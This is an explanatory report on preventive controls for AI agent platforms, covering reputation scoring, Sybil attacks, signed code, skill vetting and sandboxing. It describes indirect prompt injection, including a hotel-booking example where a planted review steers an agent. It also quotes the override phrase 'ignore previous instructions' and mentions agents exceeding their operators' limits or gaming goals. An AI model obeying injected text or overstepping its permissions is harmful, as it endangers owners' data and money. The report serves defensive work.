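# Preventive controls for agent platforms: access policies, code vetting, sandboxing and resource limits

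## What can a hosted agent damage, and what can its host do beforehand?

An agent platform is a computer system that runs software agents, or extensions to agents, that other people wrote or control. An agent is a program that acts with some independence on behalf of its owner, the person or organisation that answers for its conduct. The platform's operator gives strangers' programs access to memory, files and network connections, and some of those programs will misuse them, by design or by accident. Operators can limit the damage with preventive controls, which work before any harm occurs. They can admit agents based on their past record, check code before it runs, confine running programs, restrict what each agent may do, and cap the resources it uses.

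Software agents are older than the language models that now drive most of them. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined an agent as a program that can exercise a person's or organisation's authority, work autonomously toward a goal, and meet and interact with other agents. That definition still fits, but agents are now built differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a large language model that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through its tools, observing the outcome and starting again. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, while software called the scaffold supplies tools and memory. An inspector who has read all of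 such an agent's code therefore still does not know what it will do, because its next step depends on text it has not yet received.

### Three ways of hosting an agent

The mobile agents of the 1990s could suspend execution on one host, transfer their code and working state across the network, and resume on another host. They were attractive because a small program could process data where it was stored, under the data holder's control. Oey, Warnier and Brazier, in *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish the agent's owner, the host machine, its platform software, and the administrator who runs the platform. In a closed network all these parties know each other. On the open internet they may be strangers, and the distrust is mutual because a dishonest host can read or alter any agent it runs. Protecting agents from hosts is very hard, and the most effective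 remedies need trusted hardware.

Cloud companies now sell hosting for AI agents. On AgentCore Runtime, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, customers supply the agent and each user session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processor, memory and files. When the session ends, the service destroys the machine and wipes its memory, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. These sessions last at most eight hours. In August 2026, AWS added an option for sessions of up to fourteen days on servers in the customer's own account (InfoQ, 2026). AWS says several agents can run on one such server and share its file system to work on the same task. Customers who choose this give up some of the separation between agents.

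A personal agent often runs on its owner's own machine. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes OpenClaw, which became popular in early 2026, as an open-source assistant that people host themselves and reach through messaging services such as WhatsApp or Slack. Strangers contribute skills, which are installable extensions made of written instructions and often scripts. Users find skills in OpenClaw's registry, a public catalogue called ClawHub, and anyone can upload one. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted about 33,400 skills there in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 by mid-July. A user can install a skill by asking for it in plain words. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill lets an agent search for further skills and add them to itself, so a stranger's instructions can enter the agent without its owner having chosen them.

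OpenClaw places an installed skill's instruction file directly in the text that the model reads at the start of a session. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found no sandbox between a loaded skill and the system that executes commands, so the skill acted with the operator's privileges. Xiong and Zhang searched the readable skills for signs of twelve privileged capabilities, including running commands, using the network and handling passwords, and found at least one sign in 85% of them. Their detector matches text, so a web address alone counts as a sign of network use. The 85% therefore includes every skill that mentions such a capability, and far fewer skills abuse one.

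### What can be harmed

Jansen and Karygiannis sorted threats by who attacks whom. An agent can attack its platform by posing as another agent, accessing data it has no right to, or using so much of the machine's resources that everything else stalls. A programming error can cause the same stall. An agent can also attack other agents on the platform by reading or changing their data, posing as a well-known shop to obtain card numbers, or flooding them with messages. If the platform charges by processor time, the victim's owner also pays for the time spent handling those messages.

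The owner's data is also at risk. In the 1999 report, the main threat to that data came from dishonest hosts, which could watch everything a visiting agent did. On a personal agent, a skill from an unknown author may have access to the owner's mail, documents and passwords, so the owner needs protection from the skill.

An agent with a network connection can also harm systems whose operators have no dealings with the platform. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, tests for such damage. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its scenarios include private data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments. Many of these harms, such as the leak of a password, are irreversible, whereas an operator can restart a stalled platform.

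### Where the harm comes from

Some harm comes from people who write malicious skills. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites records of 335 malicious skills on ClawHub, many with professional documentation and harmless-looking names. The paper put the registry at more than 5,700 skills, less than a tenth of its size in summer 2026, so the count of malicious skills is an early one and a poor guide to the present total.

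An agent can also cause harm when its author is honest and its code is flawless. In prompt injection, an agent reads text and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. In the indirect form, an attacker plants the text in an email, a document or a code repository for an agent to open. This works because language models receive both instructions and data as text and have no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

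*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports the results of a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, with rounds as late as August 2026. Even the lowest rate gives a platform limited protection, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

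An agent can also overstep without an attacker. If something blocks its task, it may get around the obstacle in a way its owner never authorised. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the agencies count actions caused by an injected prompt or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed. They also advise operators to design their defences on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

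NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) had drawn a similar division between attacks through adversarial data, models with intentional backdoors, and uncompromised models that misbehave anyway, for instance by satisfying the literal wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. The division fits agent platforms loosely in one respect, because a malicious skill author usually has no access to the model and works through instructions and scripts. A skill that consists only of harmful instructions looks much like a prompt injection that the user installed on purpose.

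The cause of the damage determines which controls can help. Checking the code may catch a malicious author's work, but it can't detect a planted email that an honest agent will read next week. An author's good record is some evidence of their intentions, but weaker evidence of how the agent will respond to text nobody has written yet. Limits on what a running agent can reach apply whatever the cause, because stealing a file requires the same system functions whether a malicious author, an injected instruction or an overzealous plan prompted the theft.

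### Prevention, detection and recovery

A preventive control blocks or limits harm before it happens. Detection identifies harm or suspicious conduct under way, and recovery repairs the damage and restores service. NIST, NSA and CISA order their advice as prepare, detect, respond, recover and report, and most preventive measures fall under preparation. The agencies recommend giving agents access only to what the task needs, discarding infrastructure after one use, and allowing network connections only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. The gateway blocks forbidden connections and records the attempts for later investigation.

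Jansen and Karygiannis observed that measures to protect a platform from agents emphasise prevention, while measures to protect an agent from its platform tend toward detection, because a host can do as it likes with a program it runs and the program's owner can at best find out afterwards. A platform operator, by contrast, can refuse an agent's request before anything happens. However, a rule too strict for the task stops legitimate work, and attackers can target the safeguard itself. In Jansen and Karygiannis's example, many security policies shut down any service that writes to the audit log once the log is full, so an agent that generates enough failed logins can stop those services.

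### The reference monitor

The classic design for refusing requests is the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and everything they might use, and allows or denies each access according to a stated policy. Jansen and Karygiannis give three requirements for it.

- It must handle every access, with no way around it. A monitor that checks files opened through an agent's file tool, but ignores files opened through its command line, protects nothing.
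- It must be tamper-proof. If an agent can edit the policy, the policy binds only agents that choose to leave it alone.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test. Otherwise nobody can establish that it meets the other two requirements.

Engineers have built such monitors since the early 1980s. A language model cannot serve as its own monitor, however well its developers train it to refuse, because it is far too large to analyse in the way the requirements demand, and an attacker can tamper with its decisions through the text it reads. Several organisations reached the same conclusion in their answers to NIST's 2026 request. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the AI company Perplexity, the security firm CrowdStrike and others asked for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, which would always give the same answer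 to the same request. Such a layer can determine whether an agent may send email, but not whether a particular email is a mistake.

In Jansen and Karygiannis's account of platform protection, each agent and the platform itself would occupy separate domains, and the platform would control all traffic between them. They included conventional measures, such as access control, authentication and audit logs, and newer techniques for mobile code. Several were precursors of present controls. Signed code and signed records of the platforms an agent had visited helped a host decide whether to admit it. Proof-carrying code came with a formal proof of safety that the host could verify before running the code. Software-based fault isolation, already known as sandboxing, kept a program inside its own region of memory, and state appraisal determined which privileges an arriving agent should get. Resource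 limits were the weak point. Jansen and Karygiannis noted that Java, the basis of many agent systems at the time, had trouble accounting for the memory, processor time and network capacity that each thread used.

NIST withdrew the report on 1 August 2018. It was one of eleven publications that NIST (2018) called out of date and did not plan to revise or replace. The stated reason was that current technologies had become "significantly more complex" than those the report covered. NIST did not say that the analysis was wrong, and the report's principles are less dated than its examples. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that fundamental security principles still apply to AI agents but need adapting. NIST (2026) returned to the subject in November with a draft taxonomy of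 attacks on AI agents and their mitigations, open for comment until 18 December.

### One agent, five points of control

Suppose a travel firm wants to run a hotel-booking agent on a platform that hosts agents for many owners. At admission, the operator verifies the firm's identity and looks for a record of past conduct. The firm is new and has none, so the agent starts on restricted terms. The operator then scans the agent's code and instructions and runs it in a monitored environment. During this trial the agent contacts only hotel sites, and it passes the code check.

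The agent then starts work inside a sandbox, where it can access one folder and a list of approved hotel sites. Its permissions let it read a customer's travel dates and book rooms for up to €300 a night, but not open the customer's mailbox. Quotas cap its memory and its spending on model calls, and limit it to ten bookings a day.

A swindler hides an instruction in a review on one of the approved sites, telling the agent to copy the customer's mailbox to an outside address. The agent tries to do so. Admission and the code check could not have prevented this, because the firm is honest and the code is clean. The permission system denies access to the mailbox, and if it had not, the sandbox would have blocked the outside address. The swindler then tries a simpler message, telling visiting agents that every other hotel in town is full. The agent books the swindler's hotel at €290 a night. Every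 control allows this because booking rooms is the agent's job, and only the quota limits the loss, to ten bookings that day.

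## Can an agent's track record decide what it is allowed to do?

In the hotel example, the travel firm's booking agent started on restricted terms because the operator had no record of its conduct. A reputation-based access policy sets out how such an agent can earn wider access and lose it again. Reputation is a summary of an identity's past conduct, used to predict its future conduct. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) distinguishes it from trustworthiness, the quality that makes an agent deserve trust. Operators cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they judge an agent by its past conduct.

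The policy has six steps:

1. The operator binds the agent to an identity, such as a verified company, an account or a cryptographic key, so that later reports reach the right file.
2. It collects evidence, for instance customers' ratings, completed payments and logs of requests that the platform refused.
3. It computes a score from the evidence.
4. It compares the score with one or more thresholds.
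5. It grants the level of access that belongs to that score.
6. After each job it updates the score, and the agent's access rises or falls accordingly.

Suppose the hotel platform allows every verified agent ten bookings a day. An agent with a score of 0.80 may make fifty, and one with 0.95 may also book rooms that the customer can't cancel. The scheme is easy to run, but it protects people only if the identity in step 1 and the evidence in step 2 can be trusted. Most attacks on reputation systems target one or the other.

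### Open, curated and closed admission

Before scoring agents, the operator has to decide who can obtain an identity. Under closed admission, it deals only with parties it has named in advance. IBM's Aglets, a 1990s mobile-agent system, worked this way. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, a host running Aglets refused agents from any platform that its security policy did not list as a trusted peer.

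Under curated admission, anyone may apply and a reviewer decides which applicants to admit. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x402 Bazaar, a registry of vetted services for agents. The agents pay through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments on the web. Curation keeps out most fake identities, but services multiply faster than people can review them, and everyone depends on one authority's judgement.

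Open admission lets anyone register, as ClawHub does for skills. Reid and colleagues sort deployments on a similar scale, from one organisation that governs every agent, through several organisations under agreed rules, to open environments with no central authority. The deploying organisation has less control at each step. A closed platform can sue or expel an owner who cheats, so the score supplements the contract. An open platform often has only the score, and scores are easiest to fake there.

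### Signed code and path histories

Mobile-agent hosts had two early ways to judge a program by its origins. The more common was signed code. A signer runs the agent's code through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint, then encrypts it with a private key. The host decrypts the fingerprint with the signer's public key and compares it with one it computes from the code it received. If anyone altered the code in transit, the two fingerprints differ.

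What a signature means depends on whether the signer is the agent's author, its user or someone who has reviewed it. Jansen and Karygiannis compared an author's signature to shrink wrap on a box of software. It identifies the maker and shows that nobody has opened the package, but the maker doesn't promise that the software is fit for any purpose. A malicious author can sign malicious code, and the signature will still verify. Jansen and Karygiannis warned that many users of Authenticode, Microsoft's signing scheme, treated a signature as a reason to trust the software, which "could ultimately have disastrous consequences". They proposed a second signature from an independent reviewer, but noted that formal evaluations of secure computers had shown how hard it is to get a good review on time.

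A path history recorded which platforms an agent had visited. Each platform added a signed entry identifying itself and the next platform. The signature also covered the previous entry, so that tampering with an earlier entry would show. The receiving host could then use the history to decide whether to run the agent and how many resources to give it. Checking the history took longer with every hop. A dishonest platform could still corrupt the agent, but it could not later deny having handled it. The history did not record how the agent itself had behaved.

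### From ratings to a score

Scores based on conduct came from online auctions. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that is still a good place to start:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the amounts of positive and negative feedback. The score is the average of a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is after a given number of successes and failures. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, so an agent with a short record has a score near the middle.

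| Record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, no reports | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 good, 0 bad | 9 / 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 3 / 12 | 0.25 |
| The same agent after 90 fabricated good reports | 93 / 102 | 0.91 |

The last line shows the difficulty, because a correct calculation now ranks an agent that failed eight of its ten real customers above one that has never failed.

Jøsang and Ismail proposed a partial remedy, discounting each report according to the rater's own reputation. They multiply the belief a rater expresses by good / (good + bad + 2), where good and bad are the numbers of good and bad reports about that rater. A rater with eight good reports and no bad ones has a multiplier of 0.8, and a rater with no record has zero, so ninety reports from blank accounts would add nothing. An attacker can respond by having the ninety accounts praise one another first.

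### Weighing the rater

Two families of methods try to prevent such rings from raising their own scores. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes a method for reducing downloads of fake files in file-sharing networks. Each participant scores the others it has dealt with, and the algorithm scales these scores so that every participant's ratings add up to the same total. To compute a participant's trust, the algorithm multiplies each rater's trust by the scaled score that rater gave the participant, then adds the results. Because each trust value depends on the others, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the values settle. The result is the principal eigenvector of the matrix of scaled scores, which gives the algorithm its name.

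*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) lists EigenTrust among the systems that start from a few participants trusted in advance. In these systems, a group whose members give good ratings only to one another receives no trust until an outsider who has some trust rates one of them well. The group can get around this if some members behave well to earn trust and then give good ratings to the rest. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues reported that EigenTrust was very effective against three kinds of attack by malicious coalitions, but did poorly against one that combined two kinds of malicious peer.

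Maximum-flow ratings treat trust as a flow through a network of relationships. Each relationship has a capacity, such as the amount one party has paid another, and an agent's rating is the largest flow that can reach it from the party asking. The flow into a group of agents can't exceed the total capacity of the links into that group, however many links its members have with one another. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, honest agents have two links, each with a capacity of 10, into a group of fake identities. Even if the fakes lend one another 1,000 each, at most 20 can reach them. Unlike EigenTrust, this method gives each asker its own rating of an agent, which depends on whom the asker already deals with.

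### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party controls. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. A reputation registry records feedback from anyone except the agent's registered owner or operators. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, had not opened on the main networks by mid-May. According to Zhang and colleagues, blockchain markets held more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October.

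In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback event on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, transaction fees and payments to agents. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service.

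To find Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many identities, they looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet. They flagged groups of wallets as coordinated if they shared an original funder, whether on one chain or across chains. They excluded funders that were programs on the blockchain, since these often serve many unrelated users. Then they deleted the feedback from the flagged wallets and recomputed every agent's score.

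| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of scored feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one fabricated rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

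On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged wallets produced nearly all the feedback. Among agents that kept some feedback after the deletion, the flagged reports had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so fabricated reports can evidently lower scores as well as raise them.

A common funder does not prove a common owner, because a currency exchange or a company that funds its customers' wallets would leave the same trace. Zhang and colleagues, citing these figures, refer to "candidate coordinated campaigns". The behaviour of the largest groups strengthens the suspicion. Reviewers worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores and labels, and on Base one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues did not try to measure whether anyone lost money as a result.

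The other findings don't depend on the funding method. Between 98.7% and 100% of feedback records on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. During the whole period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base never sent the kind of transfer that x402 payments in the dollar-backed currency USDC require. The records also mixed incompatible quantities in one field, including marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary took a plain average of these values without a sensible upper or lower limit, so one extreme value could overwhelm the average even for the agent with the most reports, 1,552. With values capped at 100, the typical agent still needed only one more perfect mark to cross a threshold of 90. On Base that mark cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much.

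The ERC-8004 specification warns that an unfiltered average invites Sybil attacks, and leaves the filtering to outside services. Those services had yet to emerge, so the study shows what happens when a registry opens without them. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry define a fixed scale for each label, use a median instead of an average, tie feedback to a verifiable payment or task, and limit the influence of each funder. They also recommend that the cost of changing a score grow with the value that depends on it. A median would help least on the two of the three chains where flagged reviewers had supplied more than 90% of all reports, because an attacker needs about half of an agent's reports to control its median.

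### Downloads and account age

Many registries display simpler signals, such as a skill's install count or the age of its author's account. There is little direct evidence on these signals for agent platforms, but Ramji and colleagues tested signals similar to both. They used 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026 to measure how well different rankings predicted which new service a buyer would pay next.

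Ranking services by number of paying customers, a measure similar to a download count, put the right service first for only 3.7% of buyers. An attacker can inflate the count by paying itself from its own wallets, which costs only the transaction fees. Reaching first place on every tested buyer's list would have cost $217,539 in fees because the leading service had so many customers, but a place in the top ten would have cost only $848. Downloading a skill usually carries no fee, so download counts should be even cheaper to inflate.

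Ramji and colleagues got their best result when they weighted each relationship by the number of separate days on which payments took place. With this weighting, their best method ranked the right service first for 25.5% of buyers. An attacker can't make the days pass faster, but can open a thousand accounts today and let them all age together. Ramji and colleagues left the day-weighted variant out of their main cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting.

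### Many identities, one attacker

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur named the problem and argued that no open system can fully solve it. Without a central authority, a participant can check that two strangers are separate participants either by setting each a task that needs a whole machine's computing power or storage, or by relying on participants it has already accepted to vouch for them.

Resource tests and vouching can both let one attacker in under many identities. If an attacker has a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant, it can pass a hundred tests at once, and a test hard enough to stop it would shut out the weak participant too. If the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass repeatedly under new names. If a newcomer needs only a fixed number of participants to vouch for it, an attacker that has obtained that many identities can admit as many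 more as it likes. No large network meets the conditions that Douceur concluded an open system would need: participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of everyone, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants.

The most common answer to Sybil attacks has been to restore a central authority that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* classified 90 papers and found that about half either proposed certification or described the problem without solving it. For an agent platform, certification means verifying companies or people, so admission becomes curated rather than open. This makes identities harder to get but does not limit how many one person can hold, because one person may own ten companies. That person can also collect ten quotas.

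Ramji and colleagues assumed that fake identities would exist and designed their system, Anduin, to make them useless. To rate a new service for a buyer, Anduin looks for paths from the buyer to a service it already pays, then to another customer of that service, and from there to the new service. Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4. A second customer has paid $8 to the weather service and $8 to a new map service, and a third has paid $1 to each. The strict maximum-flow rating of the map service is 4, because the buyer's $4 payment caps the flow. The variant that performed best multiplies that cap by the number of customers who pay both services, here two, and gives a rating of 8. A fake customer can contribute to the rating only by paying real money to the honest weather service. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker can't obtain a rating higher than the total it has spent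 this way, however many identities it creates.

They then measured what an attack would cost across 813 buyers. Topping every buyer's list would cost an attacker $8,259 against the best variant, but only $358 against ordinary collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers use. The best variant was about as accurate, placing the right service first for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2% for collaborative filtering. Still, the sums are modest. Entering everyone's top 25 cost $554. Topping the list of the single largest buyer, which had spent $12,612 in the preceding 90 days, cost $291, which would not deter a thief who expected to take more than that from it.

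The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's own service. An attacker can break the second assumption by doing honest business for a while, since real customers will then build up its rating and pay it as well. Accuracy here means predicting what buyers chose next, not whether they were well served. The 813 buyers were also an unusual group, as they were the only ones out of 136,646 who went on to try an established service that was new to them within a month.

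AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the flow as a spending limit. Each trust link has a capacity in money, and a payment goes through only if the free capacity along the chosen paths covers it. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports. After a good report, it releases the capacity and adds a direct link worth as much as the payment. After a bad report, it destroys the capacity. If the buyer doesn't report, the system releases the capacity without adding a link. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk did not change, whereas a policy that only counted good reports put 10,000 times as much at risk.

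However, the system refuses many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 payments on a trust network built from Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. Even the loosest setting admitted only 50, and no routing could have found enough capacity for 44 of the others. The same setting admitted every payment on dense artificial networks, so the system may admit a larger share if the market grows. Checking a common payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21. The median agent payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was $0.01, so a check on Ethereum would typically cost more than the purchase.

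AgentValve's guarantee is also narrower than it first seems. It assumes a set of honest "TrustRoots", the participants from whom all initial trust flows, which reintroduces some central authority. It also limits only what honest buyers can lose from the system's state at a given moment, "not cumulative fraud loss", in the paper's words. If a buyer fails to notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity returns and the cheat can use it again. Both systems measure losses in money, so neither can express the loss of a customer's mailbox.

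### Throwing away a bad name

An agent with two good reports and eight bad ones scores 0.25, while a new account scores 0.50, so the agent's owner does better by starting again. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) modeled what happens when everyone can do this. A large number of players meet at random, repeatedly. They have finite lives, can change their identities, and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established players until they have built a reputation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. Distrust of newcomers therefore results from letting people discard their names, and more lenient rules can't remove it.

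The threshold an operator sets determines how many good reports a newcomer needs to gain access. With the beta formula, a newcomer with no bad reports needs three good ones to reach 0.80, 18 to reach 0.95 and 98 to reach 0.99. An honest newcomer needs as many as a cheat who has returned under a new name. This requirement deters the cheat only if he loses more by starting over than he gains from each betrayal, so honest newcomers must wait longer for more valuable access.

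*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on the paper, lists payment for identifiers among the alternatives. AgentValve does this by charging each new provider a nonrefundable fee and giving it trust equal to the fee, so splitting the same money among ten fake providers yields no more trust than spending it on one. Honest providers pay the fee too, and those with little capital start with little trust. Anduin has no entry fee, and a new service has no rating until a customer connected to the buyer tries it. For buyers with no history, Ramji and colleagues suggest starting from a curated list.

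### Good conduct followed by betrayal

A patient attacker can behave honestly to build a good reputation, then use it to commit fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales. The reputation scores did not stop the fraud, which failed because the buyer became suspicious just before paying.

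One remedy is to give old reports less weight. Jøsang and Ismail do this by multiplying the existing totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new report arrives. Without forgetting, an agent with 1,000 good reports and no bad ones could betray 51 customers in a row and still have a score above 0.95. With a factor of 0.98, those 1,000 reports together count as much as about 50 recent ones, and the score drops below 0.95 after two betrayals. Forgetting also lets an agent recover from a bad record sooner. With the same factor, an agent whose long record is entirely bad needs only 83 good jobs to reach a score of 0.80.

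Jøsang and Ismail also allow reports to be weighted by the value of the transaction, so that a hundred postcard sales don't qualify a seller to sell a painting. An attacker must then invest more before committing fraud. Forgetting old reports lets the score fall quickly after bad behaviour, but it doesn't protect the first victim. It is a useful defence where a platform can tolerate one bad booking. When a single act does irreversible harm, such as leaking a password, the score falls too late. A good record is then a poor reason to grant access, unless the agent's owner has more to lose than the attack could bring in.

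### Sold and stolen identities

The score belongs to an identity, and that identity can change owners. Under ERC-8004, each agent is a transferable token. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the ratings stay attached to the agent's number, so the new owner also gets the record. Transfers can have an innocent purpose. Xiong and colleagues found an account linked to one platform, Nookplot, that had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses.

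Because these transfers are public, an operator could reset an agent's score whenever its token is transferred. A seller can avoid the reset by handing over the password or private key, or by selling the company that owns the agent, since neither changes the registry. To catch such a sale, the operator would have to re-verify the owner from time to time, which is feasible on a curated platform with a few hundred owners but hardly feasible in an open registry.

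An agent's private key can also be stolen without warning. A signature identifies its owner only while the key stays secret, and a thief can sign anything until the owner notices and has the key revoked. The victim loses reputation as well as access, because the thief's conduct goes on the victim's record. Jansen and Karygiannis listed damage to a legitimate agent's reputation among the harms of impersonation. The most reputable identities on a platform are therefore the most valuable to thieves and need the strictest protection from operators.

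### A record earned with another model or at another task

An owner can also change an agent while keeping its name. ERC-8004 lets owners replace the file that describes an agent without changing the agent's number. Code signing would reveal a change to the program, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But many agents call a language model that runs on another company's computers, and that model can change while the signed code stays the same. An agent would keep its score if it switched between the strongest and weakest models in Gray Swan's contest, even though the success rate of injected instructions was 17 times higher against the weakest.

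Records transfer poorly between tasks for a similar reason. A thousand successful hotel bookings are weak evidence that an agent will handle a mailbox well, because it will meet different text there and can do different damage. When Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on several blockchains, they found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on different chains, so a score in one registry did not predict the score in another. The data contained so much fabricated feedback that this result can't show whether the agents' performance really differed.

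Operators can respond by keeping a separate record for each task and for each version of an agent, including its model and instructions. But every update then resets the agent's record, which gives owners a reason to put off security fixes. Operators can compromise by carrying over part of the record. Suppose the booking agent has 98 good reports, no bad ones and a score of 0.99 when its owner installs a new model. A complete reset would lower its score to 0.50. If the operator keeps a tenth of the old reports, the score is 10.8 / 11.8, or about 0.92. The agent can then keep making fifty bookings a day, but it must build up its record with the new model before it can book non-refundable rooms again.

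## How is an agent's code checked before it runs?

An agent's good record is only weak evidence about a version that nobody has run yet. An operator can learn something about that version by vetting it, which means checking its code and instructions before they run. Static analysis examines the text without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the code in a monitored test environment. These checks take anywhere from a fraction of a second to hours of an expert's time.

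Suppose someone publishes a harmless skill called Receipt Sorter, made up of a page of instructions and a short script. The instructions tell the agent to read the receipts in one folder, enter them in a spreadsheet and email the monthly total to the owner's accountant. The script looks up exchange rates for foreign receipts. To do this, it reads an access key stored on the owner's machine and sends the key to the exchange-rate service that issued it.

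### From fingerprints to human reviewers

The check that takes the least work compares a file's hash, the short fingerprint also used in code signing, with the hashes of known malware. A match means analysts have already identified this exact file as malicious. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the file is safe, because changing one character gives a file a new hash. The lookup finds no match for Receipt Sorter because it is new, and it would find none for new malware either.

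Pattern matching searches for text or code that often occurs in malicious programs, such as commands that read stored passwords. It can catch new malware that reuses old techniques. It would probably flag Receipt Sorter, because the script reads a key and contacts the internet, as a password-stealing script would. A pattern rule can detect text but cannot determine its purpose. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran pattern rules over the skills at their firm, Workloft. The rules flagged skills that told the agent to disregard the phrase "ignore previous instructions".

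Data-flow analysis follows values through the code. The tool parses the script into operations, marks sensitive sources, such as stored keys, and sinks through which data can leave, such as network requests, and looks for paths between them. In Receipt Sorter it would find that the key goes to the exchange-rate service and that the script doesn't send the receipts anywhere. This is more informative than the pattern match, but it doesn't show that the service issued the key. The tool may also fail to determine where data goes when a program builds an address while running. The email to the accountant doesn't appear in the analysis because it is in the instructions, not the script.

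A language model can read both. Code Insight, a tool from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reads a skill's instruction file, then the scripts and other resources it mentions. According to VirusTotal (2026), it summarises what the skill actually does, including whether it downloads and runs outside code, accesses sensitive data or contains instructions that could coerce the agent. In February 2026 it used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Such a model would probably recognise that Receipt Sorter's key belongs to the exchange-rate service and that the email fits the skill's purpose, but another model might judge the skill differently. Because the skill's author also wrote the text the model reads, they can use prompt injection against the checker as well as the agent.

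In dynamic analysis, the operator gives Receipt Sorter some sample receipts on an isolated machine and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This shows what the skill does, including through any code it downloads during the test, but only in the situations the test creates. For example, if all the sample receipts are in the owner's currency, the script never contacts the exchange-rate service. A malicious script can also wait for a certain date, and the agent following the instructions may act differently next time. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes tests of this kind as the most accurate signal of risk, but too resource-intensive to run easily across a whole registry.

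Human review takes the most labor of any method. A reviewer can ask the author why a skill needs a key, look into the author's background and decide whether such a skill belongs on the platform at all. At fifteen minutes each, reading ClawHub's roughly 68,000 skills once would take one person about 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, and authors would keep publishing updates during that time.

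### Why instructions are harder to check than code

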